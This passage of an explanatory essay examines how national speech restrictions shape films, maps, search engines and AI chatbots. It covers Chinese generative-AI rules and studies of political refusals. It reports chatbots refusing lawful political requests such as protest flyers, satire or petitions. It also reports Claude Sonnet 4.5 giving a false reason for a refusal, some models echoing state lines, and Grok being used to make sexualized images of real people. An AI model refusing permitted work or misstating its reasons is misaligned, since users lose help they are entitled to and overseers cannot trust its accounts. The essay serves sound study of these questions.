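Section 86a of Germany's Criminal Code makes it a crime to display the symbols of unconstitutional organizations, including the swastika, in public. An exemption called the social adequacy clause covers art, science and the depiction of current or historical events, so German cinemas could show the swastikas in *Inglourious Basterds*. Games did not benefit from the exemption. In 1998 a Frankfurt court ruled against the swastikas in *Wolfenstein 3D*, a game in which the player shoots Nazis, and publishers then removed such symbols from the German versions of their games.

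DW's *Germany lifts video game swastika ban* reports that the German edition of *Wolfenstein II* (2017) removed Hitler's mustache and replaced the swastika on the Nazi flag with another symbol. The German script also called the Nazis "the Regime". A law meant to keep Nazism from returning led to a game that hid who its villains were, much like the 1952 German release of *Casablanca*.

In August 2018 the German states' youth protection authority reinterpreted the law, though parliament had not amended it. The industry association, game (2018), announced that the board that sets age ratings for games could now decide case by case whether the exemption applied, as already happened with films.

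The ban now passes the three-part test fairly well. It is public and reasonably clear, it protects the democratic order and the people Nazis threaten, and the exemption keeps it from covering works that criticize Nazism. The old treatment of games failed on proportionality, because reviewing each game was an obvious, milder alternative. Even then it was hardly political censorship, because it protected nobody in office and the industry could campaign openly against it for years.

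An AI model trained in 2017 to refuse swastikas in artwork for German games would have been out of date a year later, when the authorities dropped the rule.

### Thailand's lèse-majesté law

Section 112 does much worse on the test, because it is vague and its penalties are disproportionate. Courts can count each post as a separate offense. In 2021 a Bangkok court sentenced Anchan Preelert, a former civil servant, to 87 years for sharing audio clips that criticized the monarchy, then halved the term because she had pleaded guilty. Thai Lawyers for Human Rights, a legal aid group, has counted more than 270 people charged under the law since late 2020.

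Spain, like Thailand, punishes insults to its king. A Spanish court sentenced the Basque politician Arnaldo Otegi to a year in prison for calling the king the head of the torturers, but in 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Spain had violated his freedom of expression. Spaniards can also openly campaign to repeal the law.

In Thailand, campaigning against a speech restriction is itself dangerous. The Constitutional Court ruled that the Move Forward party's promise to amend Section 112 amounted to an attempt to overthrow the political system, then dissolved the party in 2024. The German games industry, by contrast, lobbied successfully against a speech restriction. A ban on arguing against the rule is probably the best single sign of political censorship. A developer that withholds the flyer in Bangkok may have good reasons for staying in Thailand, but it is helping to enforce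 a rule of this kind.

### xAI's geoblock on sexualized images

A company can also apply a legitimate restriction too narrowly. In late 2025, people on X used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of real women and children. California's attorney general cited an analysis of 20,000 images xAI generated between Christmas and New Year. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, some of whom appeared to be minors, according to The Nightly's *X blocks Grok from editing real people into bikinis after abuse allegations*.

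On January 14, 2026, X announced two measures, according to a statement quoted by DW. It said it was geoblocking the generation of revealing images of real people where such images are illegal, and that it had blocked the Grok account, for all users, from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) described the editing block as limited to those places too, but X's statement contains no such limit. A day later, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the editing block wasn't working yet.

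Critics found the geoblock too narrow, and the three-part test helps explain why. Any government could justify a ban on sexualized images of people who haven't consented, because it protects their rights and reputations, which is a permitted aim, and barely restricts public debate. But X's geoblock depends on the law where the user is, and the person pictured, who is the one harmed, may live somewhere else. A user in a country with no such law could still generate images of a woman in California, and anyone could then share them.

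That doesn't justify banning every such image everywhere. A swimwear company may want pictures of a model who has consented to them, and a cartoonist may want to draw a president in a bathing suit. A worldwide rule based on consent, with some room for satire, would address the harm better than a rule based on clothing and the user's location. A developer should keep the restriction required by the Thai law as local as it can, but it should extend this protection beyond the places where the law requires it.

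### Orders, pressure and self-censorship

All three cases involve published law, but companies often restrict speech without any legal order. A formal demand cites a law and comes from someone with the power to enforce it, so a company can publish it or challenge it in court. An official applies informal pressure by conveying the government's wishes without issuing an order, perhaps over lunch or through a business partner. A company self-censors when it removes content to avoid displeasing an authority that has made no formal demand. Informal pressure often causes this, but a company may also act on its own guess about what the authority wants.

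Governments that want to avoid scrutiny therefore have a reason to prefer hints. A company that complies with a hint can't honestly tell its users that the law required the cut.

*Made in Hollywood, Censored by Beijing* (2020) is the most detailed account of how this works in film. PEN America, a writers' organization that defends free expression, based it on published reporting and two rounds of interviews with producers, screenwriters and financiers in late 2019 and early 2020. Most agreed to talk only if they weren't named. Disney, Sony, Universal, Warner Bros., Paramount and their trade association either declined to comment or did not reply.

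China's published film law, in force since 2017, bans content that harms "national dignity, honor or interests". Hardly anyone could tell from that phrase which scenes to cut. Officials usually explain what they want by phone or in person, so a demand resembles a negotiation and leaves no record that could embarrass them later. "There's no document, no checklist," one producer told PEN America. Officials can also reverse an approval, as they did when they pulled *Django Unchained* from cinemas after it had opened and gave no reason.

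Studios have a lot to lose by offending Chinese officials. China normally gives studios a share of ticket sales on only 34 foreign films a year, and officials choose the release dates. They can also retaliate against a studio's other business. After Disney released *Kundun*, a 1997 film about the Dalai Lama, China barred the film's production company from doing business there for five years. In 1998 Disney's chief executive, Michael Eisner, apologized for the film to China's premier.

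### What PEN America could and couldn't show

PEN America describes some cuts that censors directly demanded. To release *Skyfall* in China, for instance, its makers had to remove a scene in which an assassin kills a Chinese security guard. We know much less about who requested which changes in PEN America's other main cases.

*Red Dawn* (2012) is an example of informal pressure. The filmmakers shot a story about a Chinese invasion of the United States, then digitally changed the flags and insignia to make the invaders North Korean. The Los Angeles Times reported that Chinese diplomats had raised concerns through a film company.

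The best evidence of self-censorship comes from Sony emails about *Pixels* (2015) that hackers published. Sony's executives removed a shot of aliens damaging the Great Wall because they decided it could hurt the film's chances in China. No official appears to have asked them to. They cut the shot from every version because, one executive explained, if they changed only the Chinese version, bloggers would compare the two and the press would "call us out".

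Paramount's executives wanted to change the dialogue in *World War Z* (2013) so that it no longer suggested the zombie virus came from China. One of them anonymously told TheWrap that the studio hoped for a Chinese release, which the film never got. The change removed part of the story's point, because Max Brooks, who wrote the novel, had chosen China when he needed a government that would suppress news of an outbreak.

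Marvel's motive for turning the hero's Tibetan mentor into a Celt in *Doctor Strange* (2016) is less clear. C. Robert Cargill, one of the writers, said that a Tibetan character could have kept the film from being released in China, then stressed that this was his own justification and not Marvel's. Some commentators blamed Hollywood's habit of giving Asian roles to white actors, and both explanations could be true.

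When PEN America wrote its report, it had only the trailer for *Top Gun: Maverick* to go on. In 2019, viewers noticed that Tom Cruise's jacket in the trailer no longer had the Taiwanese and Japanese flags from the 1986 film. Paramount, which was working with the Chinese company Tencent, did not comment. When the film came out in 2022, both flags were back and the film had no Chinese release. The studio was able to reverse its decision, whatever the original reason.

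PEN America acknowledges that nobody could compile a full list of cases. Its examples come mostly from leaks, anonymous sources and attentive viewers, so we can't use them to estimate what share of films studios changed or how often they resisted. PEN America also can't count the films that were never made because executives expected trouble, and these may be the largest effect. Even a complete record of meetings wouldn't always show the motive, since a writer who avoids a Tibetan character may be thinking about Chinese officials, Chinese audiences or neither.

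The Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused PEN America of a double standard and called its report "US-style censorship" (Zhang, 2020, *PEN America imposes double standards of free expression in Hollywood*). But PEN America can't keep a film out of cinemas. The organization also discusses how the Pentagon lends equipment and expertise to films that reflect well on the US military. That is a form of government influence, though a studio can decline the help and still release its film.

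AI developers' decisions are even harder to trace. A studio that cuts a shot usually has a script or an earlier version that someone might leak, but a developer may simply leave a subject out of the examples of good answers it uses in training.

### Whose map?

Political edits to a map can be difficult to refuse because the unedited version may already take a side. *Abominable* (2019), an animated film by DreamWorks and the Shanghai company Pearl Studio, briefly shows a map with the nine-dash line, which China uses to claim most of the South China Sea. An international tribunal found no legal basis for that claim in 2016.

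Vietnamese cinemas showed the film for about ten days before withdrawing it. Philippine cinemas stopped showing it on October 15, according to BusinessWorld's *PHL, Malaysia ban Abominable* (2019). Malaysia would have allowed the film without the map, but Universal, the distributor, refused to cut the scene and gave up the Malaysian release, according to DW's *Malaysia blocks 'Abominable' over South China Sea* (2019).

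In refusing Malaysia's demand, Universal appeared to do what supporters of a single worldwide standard recommend, but it also kept China's claim in a children's film. Universal had a Chinese partner and therefore a strong commercial reason to keep the claim in. We don't know whether principle or commercial interest mattered more. Malaysia's demand probably fails the test of necessity, since a few seconds of a cartoon are unlikely to threaten its security. Still, removing the disputed border for everyone would have been fairer than keeping it everywhere or cutting it in one country.

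Google takes the opposite approach and draws different borders for different users. Google Maps showed Kashmir as fully Indian to users in India, but marked it as disputed with a dotted line for users elsewhere, including in Pakistan, according to NDTV's *Google Maps redraws disputed borders depending on where you are*. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the Russian version of Google Maps drew a solid border between Crimea and the rest of Ukraine, while the American version drew a dotted line, according to NPR's *Google Maps displays Crimean border differently*.

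Google says it stays neutral in border disputes and follows local laws in countries where it has a local version of Maps. But people familiar with the process said in The Business Standard's *Google redraws the borders on maps based on who’s viewing* that the preferences of diplomats, policymakers and Google's own executives also influence the borders.

Google Maps treated the gulf between Mexico and the United States the same way in February 2025. After the US government updated its official database of place names, users in the United States began to see "Gulf of America", users in Mexico saw "Gulf of Mexico", and everyone else saw both, according to Google's *Gulf of America name change in the U.S.* The app determines the country from information on the phone, including its SIM card and network, so an American who prefers the old name can't simply switch to it. Google described this as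 its usual practice when official names differ, and DW quoted it as saying that users "see their official local name".

Although the executive order doesn't bind private companies, some came under pressure to adopt the new name. The day after Google made the change, the White House began barring Associated Press reporters from some events because the agency still called the water the Gulf of Mexico. Google had announced its plan two weeks earlier, so these restrictions can't explain Google's decision, but they show that informal pressure over names isn't confined to China. In May, Mexico's president said her government had sued Google, arguing that the United States could rename only its own part of the gulf.

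Showing each country its own map favors governments over their critics, though it treats governments fairly evenly, since any of them can have its preferred version at home. It also lets Google keep operating in countries such as India, where publishing the wrong border is a crime. But an Indian student sees no sign that Kashmir's status is disputed, while a student in Brazil does. The Indian student needs that information more, because India is part of the dispute. The practice also rewards governments that pass strict map laws. Pakistan claims Kashmir too, yet its users saw the disputed version.

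If India allowed it, Google could make the maps much fairer by adding a small label saying that Indian law requires this border and that others dispute it. A one-sided answer from a chatbot is even harder to justify, because a chatbot can explain a dispute in a sentence. If a user asks which country Srinagar is in, it can say that India governs the city and Pakistan claims it. If India prohibited even that sentence, the law would be suppressing any mention of the disagreement, which is hard to defend as protecting national security.

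### China's rules for generative AI

China regulates chatbots by law, but following the rules involves a good deal of guesswork. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold core socialist values and prohibits content that incites subversion, promotes separatism or harms "the nation's image". Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Article 21 allows penalties under other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law.

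The regulator counted 238 registered services in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers must write at least 500 test questions that their model should refuse, covering risks such as subversion and separatism, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. They also need at least 500 questions that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. These questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 has the same purpose.

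The limit on refusals means a developer can't comply by training its model to avoid Chinese politics altogether. The model has to discuss the political system without saying anything the regulator would object to. This gives developers a reason to train their models to give approved answers. That may help explain why Frank found that Alibaba's newer models refused less and followed the party line more closely, though only Alibaba could confirm this explanation.

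The measures are public, but they do badly on the rest of the three-part test. "Harming the nation's image" could describe almost any criticism, and protecting a country's image isn't a permitted aim. Chinese AI developers also write their own test questions, so they have to guess where the limits are and have good reason to err on the side of caution. They therefore censor themselves, in addition to facing a formal demand.

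### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, February 2026) measured how nine models handled Chinese politics. Four were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek), and five were versions of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT. Pan and Xu drew 145 questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that China had censored on social media. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

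When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The other models refused between 0 and 2.8%. CEIAS gives the range for Chinese models as 30 to 60%, which leaves out ChatGLM's 10%.

Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong about 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the foreign models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the foreign models' range, so the evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on refusals.

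Pan and Xu considered several explanations other than regulation. The models refused less in English than in Chinese, but that difference was far smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. If censored Chinese training text caused the refusals, the models should have refused much less in English. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also mostly disappeared on the 30 least sensitive questions, whereas Chinese models should have refused more on harmless subjects too if they were simply less capable or designed for different customers.

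ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, was also the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect. That fits the theory that the rules increased refusals, but as Pan and Xu point out, ChatGLM originated at a university and may have refused less for that reason.

These models are now old, and the tests used programming interfaces rather than the apps most people use, which may censor more. Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot sometimes told users to change the subject and then erased the whole conversation. In *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, Zhang's (2025) small comparison of five chatbots, DeepSeek answered a question about differing views of the events of June 1989 by praising the party's development goals.

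### Changing one thing at a time

A model with a high refusal rate may simply be cautious about everything. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) tested what the models were cautious about. The researchers wrote 216 lawful, nonviolent requests, as if from an ordinary citizen, about 18 policies such as a minimum wage or rules for online speech. They changed only the names of the cities and the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place.

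Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the English requests about China, 24.0% of those about foreign countries and 28.5% of those about invented places. For example, Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain that difference, because the task was the same.

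Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request would mobilize people. In one version the user wanted help organizing others, for instance for a petition or a strike. In the other, the user was researching and writing alone. The Chinese models refused 59.7% of the organizing requests and 32.6% of the solitary ones. This held even when the user supported the government:

| What the user wanted to do | Supporting the government | Opposing the government |
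|---|---|---|
| Research and write alone | 23.6% refused | 41.7% refused |
| Organize other people | 53.7% refused | 65.7% refused |

Organizing raised refusals by about 27 percentage points, while opposing the government raised them by 15. For nonpolitical activities, such as a charity book drive, organizing made a difference of only 8 points.

This pattern matches earlier research on Chinese social media. In 2013 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors left a lot of harsh criticism online but removed posts that could lead people to act together, including posts that supported the government. The models were less selective, refusing 41.7% of the requests that asked only for criticism of a government, even though such requests pose little risk of a protest.

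When asked to classify the same requests, three of the four models could tell solitary criticism from organizing, correctly labeling the criticism as unlikely to mobilize anyone 95.2% of the time. Doubao refused to classify some of the organizing requests about China.

In Chinese, the effect of organizing was almost the same, at 29 points, but the effect of naming China shrank from 62 points in English to about 20. Part of the reason is that the models often deflected instead of refusing, doing so in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Counting deflections as failures to help makes the effect of naming China larger, though still smaller than in English.

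These results are strong evidence that the models restrict politics in China more than politics elsewhere, and restrict organizing more than expressing opinions. A rule that stops people from organizing a peaceful petition for a minimum wage doesn't protect anyone's reputation or prevent violence. It more plausibly protects a government that fears any organization it doesn't control.

### Why a comparison by origin can't settle the cause

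Pan and Xu define censorship as restrictions that companies make because a government compels them, but they say their data can't show that China's rules made the models behave this way. Chinese and American models differ in their laws, training data, customers, engineers and engineering methods. Researchers can't randomly assign developers to countries and compare the results.

There are also very few developers to compare. Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models were especially strict about political harms, such as rigging an election, or stricter about harmful requests in general. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for political requests. But about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four produce a difference at least that large. When they dropped GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference vanished.

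The experiments that change only the country's name avoid this problem, because they compare each model with itself. They show what a model responds to, but not why it responds that way. A Chinese developer might have trained it to satisfy the regulator, ordinary safety training might have made it cautious about discussing protests, or it might have learned that caution from text that China had censored.

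American models give us reason to take the other explanations seriously. In the same experiment, they refused 22.9% of requests about China and almost none about other places, though no Chinese regulator had approved them. The refusals may have been meant to protect users, since organizing a strike is more dangerous in Shenzhen than in Toronto. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that researchers also found GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Chinese state media in the training data could cause this difference without any order to the developer.

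Comparing the same model before and after a change in the rules would provide better evidence, particularly if the developer changed nothing else. Internal documents like Sony's emails would be better still. For now, the most direct evidence is an announcement by the Chinese regulator, which Pan and Xu quote. After an enforcement campaign in 2025, the regulator said that companies including 360, a Chinese security and search firm, had improved how accurately their systems blocked politically sensitive content. The regulator may have exaggerated, since regulators like to advertise their success, and it didn't say how much of any model's behavior the campaign explains. But the announcement does link government enforcement to changes in particular companies' products.

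## Whether a country's restrictions stay inside that country

People who disagree about whether a chatbot should obey Thai law in Bangkok mostly agree that Thai law shouldn't govern what it writes in Sydney. Even a developer that applies Article 19 everywhere would keep some restrictions local, such as one country's ban on naming abused children. All three positions therefore assume that companies can keep a restriction local, which they have often failed to do.

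### How restrictions spread

Studios often make special versions of films for China, but MGM turned the Chinese invaders in *Red Dawn* into North Koreans for every market, including the United States. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2011 that the changes cost less than $1 million and that potential distributors had feared the original would hurt their business in China. A separate Chinese version wouldn't have reassured them, because the original would still have existed.

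In 2020, Zoom, the American video meeting company, enforced a Chinese restriction on people outside mainland China. In May and early June, the Chinese government told Zoom about four public meetings commemorating the Tiananmen massacre and demanded that it end them and close the hosts' accounts. Zoom left one meeting alone because nobody from mainland China had joined it. It ended the other three and suspended or closed the hosts' accounts, although two of the hosts were in the United States and one was in Hong Kong. Zoom explained that it ended whole meetings because it could not block participants from a single country. It restored the accounts, promised that Chinese demands would no longer affect anyone outside mainland China, and began building a tool to block participants by location.

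That December, US prosecutors charged a Zoom employee in China with helping to disrupt such meetings. They alleged that he and others fabricated evidence that the hosts were breaking Zoom's rules, such as by supporting terrorism. Blocking by location doesn't help against this tactic, because a company enforces its rules on terrorism everywhere.

Microsoft's censorship of Bing for China has affected searches elsewhere. In 2022, Citizen Lab tested Bing's autocomplete suggestions for people's names. In the United States and Canada, Bing left out names that are politically sensitive in China far more often than chance could explain, in both Chinese and English. Microsoft blamed a misconfiguration and said it had fixed it. A year earlier, on the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, Bing had shown no images for "tank man" to users in several Western countries, which Microsoft attributed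 to human error.

Better software and more careful staff could have prevented most of what happened at Zoom and Bing, but not the changes to *Red Dawn*, because MGM intended the new version for all audiences.

### Courts that order worldwide removal

Courts sometimes order companies to apply a restriction worldwide. Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a former distributor, Datalink, of selling Equustek's products as its own and stealing its trade secrets. Datalink ignored court orders and kept selling online. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from the Canadian version of its search engine, but Datalink moved the material to new pages, and most of its buyers were outside Canada. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that Google remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide. A few months later, a federal judge in California ruled that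 the order was unenforceable in the United States.

The European Union's top court decided two similar cases in the autumn of 2019. In one, *Google v CNIL*, the French data protection authority had fined Google €100,000 for not applying the "right to be forgotten" worldwide. This right lets people have some search results about themselves removed. The court ruled that EU law requires Google to remove the results only within the EU, and to at least seriously discourage people there from finding them through a foreign version of the site. But it added that national authorities could still order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

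Nine days later, the court ruled in the case of Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician who wanted Facebook to delete a post calling her a "corrupt oaf". It held that EU law doesn't stop an Austrian court from ordering Facebook to delete such a post worldwide, as long as international law allows it.

Few people outside Canada lost anything of value when Datalink disappeared from their search results. An insult to a politician is much closer to lèse-majesté, and if Austria can order such an insult removed worldwide, Thailand can claim the same power over insults to its king. The California ruling suggests that an order's reach in practice depends on what other countries' courts allow and what the company fears.

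Chatbot developers can also respond to a local complaint by restricting their chatbot worldwide, without any court order. In late 2024, users in many countries noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever certain names came up. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. The cause appeared to be an output filter, which OpenAI could have applied only in Australia.

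### The flyer request, sent from Australia

In March 2026, Oversight Board researchers ran a test similar to the Sydney half of the flyer example. They sent English prompts from an Australian internet address to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The prompts concerned five places that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, the prompts covered four targets: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general.

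One of the seven prompts asked for a protest flyer against the target, and another asked for a satirical limerick about it. Three asked for a yes or no on whether the target had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. The researchers sent every prompt five times and, after some technical failures, collected 13,524 responses. Software sorted these into refusals and compliant answers, and matched human readers' judgments 97% of the time. A flyer that praised its target counted as a refusal, so the refusal figures include some deflections.

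The average refusal rates for critical material, 34% for the restrictive places and 14% for the permissive ones, conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
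| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.1, which isn't in the table, refused almost half of these requests even for Chile, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. (The Board calls the two Anthropic models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but its list of versions shows 4.1 and 4.5.)

The most informative comparison is between the two Google models. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the requests about restrictive places and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, even though Google faces the same laws whichever model it sells. Google could evidently build a model without these refusals, whatever caused them.

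Gemini 3 Pro cited Thai law when it refused a request made from Australia for a flyer against the King of Thailand. It said it couldn't produce "content that critiques the King of Thailand or violates lèse-majesté laws".

The refusals didn't follow the law very closely, though. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer against Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Taiwan protects political speech well and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. There are too few cases to be sure, but the results fit a general association between a place and political trouble better than knowledge of its criminal code.

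Models also gave false reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down four of five requests for a flyer against Erdoğan, and in one reply it said it couldn't target world leaders and that "this applies to any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The Board warns that a model's account of its own behavior is unreliable, so even Gemini's mention of lèse-majesté doesn't prove that the law caused the refusal.

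### Opinions about governments

The models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time for both the permissive and the restrictive governments. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones.

The reasoning that some models produced before answering helps explain the apparent contradiction in these results. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers about permissive places. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, advised against supporting the Chinese Communist Party, citing human rights, but also answered that there were no good reasons to protest against Xi Jinping. The second answer may be sensible safety advice, but it doesn't address the question asked, because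 a protest can be dangerous and still have good reasons behind it.

A few models that often give opinions account for most of these differences, because models that rarely do hardly affect the average. DeepSeek V3.2 answered often, and all 60 of its opinions about China favored the authorities. The two groups of places hardly differed on violence, with refusal rates above 90% for both.

### What the Australian test leaves open

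All the requests came from one country in one language, so the study can't show whether a user in Bangkok, or one writing in Thai, would get more refusals. It also didn't test the consumer apps.

The Australian address matters less than it seems. A model reached this way normally isn't told where the request came from, and the flyer prompt began with the statement that there was a protest in the country concerned. A model could reasonably infer, for example, that the user was in Thailand and might go to prison. The Board worries about demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against China or Saudi Arabia, but they would probably mention Brisbane, and nobody tested prompts that did. The limerick prompt didn't mention a protest, and most models refused it less often than the flyer prompt. That difference also fits Liu and colleagues' finding that Chinese models are especially likely to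 avoid helping people organize.

After adjustment for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for restrictive places as for permissive ones, but with only ten places, the plausible range runs from under 3 to 27. The cause is also uncertain, because restrictive places differ from permissive ones in many ways besides their speech laws. The developers could help explain the results, but Meta declined to comment to Osmonbekov, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

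The refusals probably came from training, because the researchers switched off the cloud providers' optional safety filters and used a neutral system prompt that told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly. If so, the same refusals will appear in other companies' products built on these models, even if those companies have never done business in Thailand.

### State media in the training data

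A government can also influence chatbots abroad without demanding anything of a developer. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) presents six linked studies that trace one way this can happen.

Chinese authorities write some news articles centrally and direct newspapers across the country to print them. One study took about 530,000 of these articles, plus nearly 200,000 from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas, and searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. It found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia in CulturaX. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages were on known government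 or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the material.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models. They gave five models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

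To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained three copies of Llama 2, an older open-weight model whose original training data included very little Chinese. They trained one copy on the centrally written articles, another on other state-controlled news on similar subjects, and a third on general Chinese web text. After 6,400 articles, the first copy's Chinese answers about China were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects in the same direction. After 64,000 articles, the first copy's answers described China as a democracy, while those of the copy trained on general web text still described it as an autocratic state.

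The effect also appeared in other languages and scripts, including English. Of those tested, it was strongest in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and then in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. Articles that officials wrote for newspaper readers in mainland China could therefore affect a model's answers in Taipei.

The experiment may exaggerate the effect, because the model saw the articles at the end of its training, when new text tends to have the most influence. Commercial developers mix such articles with far more text of other kinds. To see whether commercial models showed the same pattern, Waight and colleagues asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each came from. On questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favorable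 75.3% of the time. On other subjects they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. When an AI model judged the answers to questions about China, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o's answers and 88.2% for Claude Opus's.

*AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that when ChatGPT was asked in English whether China is a democracy, it said that China isn't generally considered one. When asked in Chinese, it said that the answer depends on how one defines democracy.

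People writing in Chinese may also be more favorable to China than people writing in English, even without state influence. The last study addresses this by comparing 37 countries, including Thailand, Turkey and Vietnam, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favorably in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages differed little, or the local ones were slightly more critical. The pattern did not appear when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States and China, so these languages don't make models more positive about every government. Still, this is a correlation, and countries without a free press have other things in common that might explain it.

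According to Tang, the researchers said publicly that they had found no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence chatbots. Intent makes little difference to users, because the effect can occur without any official asking for it and is hard to remove either way.

Most of the commercial models in the Nature paper date from 2023 and 2024, but Waight and colleagues have since tested newer ones for a companion website. All the newer models still gave more favorable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the link with press freedom remained strong. They also completed many more of the state phrases, as expected of larger models. DeepSeek V4 Pro strongly favored the Chinese government in English too, so switching languages would not help its users much.

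### A study that found little effect of language

By contrast, *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found "only marginal differences" when it repeated an English-language test in Russian, French and Chinese. The test gave four models from the United States, China and Russia neutral descriptions of 109 historical events, such as the First Opium War, together with the views of two of the countries involved. Each model had to choose one view, or say that both were correct or both misleading.

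Their detailed results vary more by language than that. On the 14 events involving the United States and China, GPT-4o mini chose the American view 11 times in English, 8 times in Chinese and 6 times in Russian. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 called both views equally correct 6 times in English and 13 times in French. With 14 events, a few changed answers move the percentages a lot, so these figures neither establish a language effect nor provide good evidence against one.

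The studies also measure different things. Salnikov and colleagues supplied both countries' arguments in the prompt, so the model only had to choose between them. In the Nature study, the model had to write the answer itself, using whatever it had learned in that language, which is where state media would likely matter most. The Nature study's method is also more sensitive, because it records only which of two answers is more favorable. A model whose Chinese answers were always very slightly more favorable to Beijing would score 100%. Claude Opus's score of 88.2% therefore shows that the difference was consistent but gives little indication of its size.

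The language of a question can affect a model's political answer even where state media are an unlikely explanation. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models a 62-statement political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the relative positions of the two models in four or five of the ten possible pairs, with the number depending on the language and on whether the statements were about economic or social issues. Some of those pairs were nearly tied in English, and rewording the statements changed the size of the shifts and occasionally their direction. The paper also cites work by Weeber and colleagues that found very few differences across five Western European languages.

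A difference between a model's answers in two languages doesn't by itself show that a government's restrictions have spread. The evidence of such spread is strongest for Chinese, where researchers found the state's wording in the training data and showed that adding it changes a model's answers. The only evidence for Thai is a correlation.

### Which restrictions can stay local

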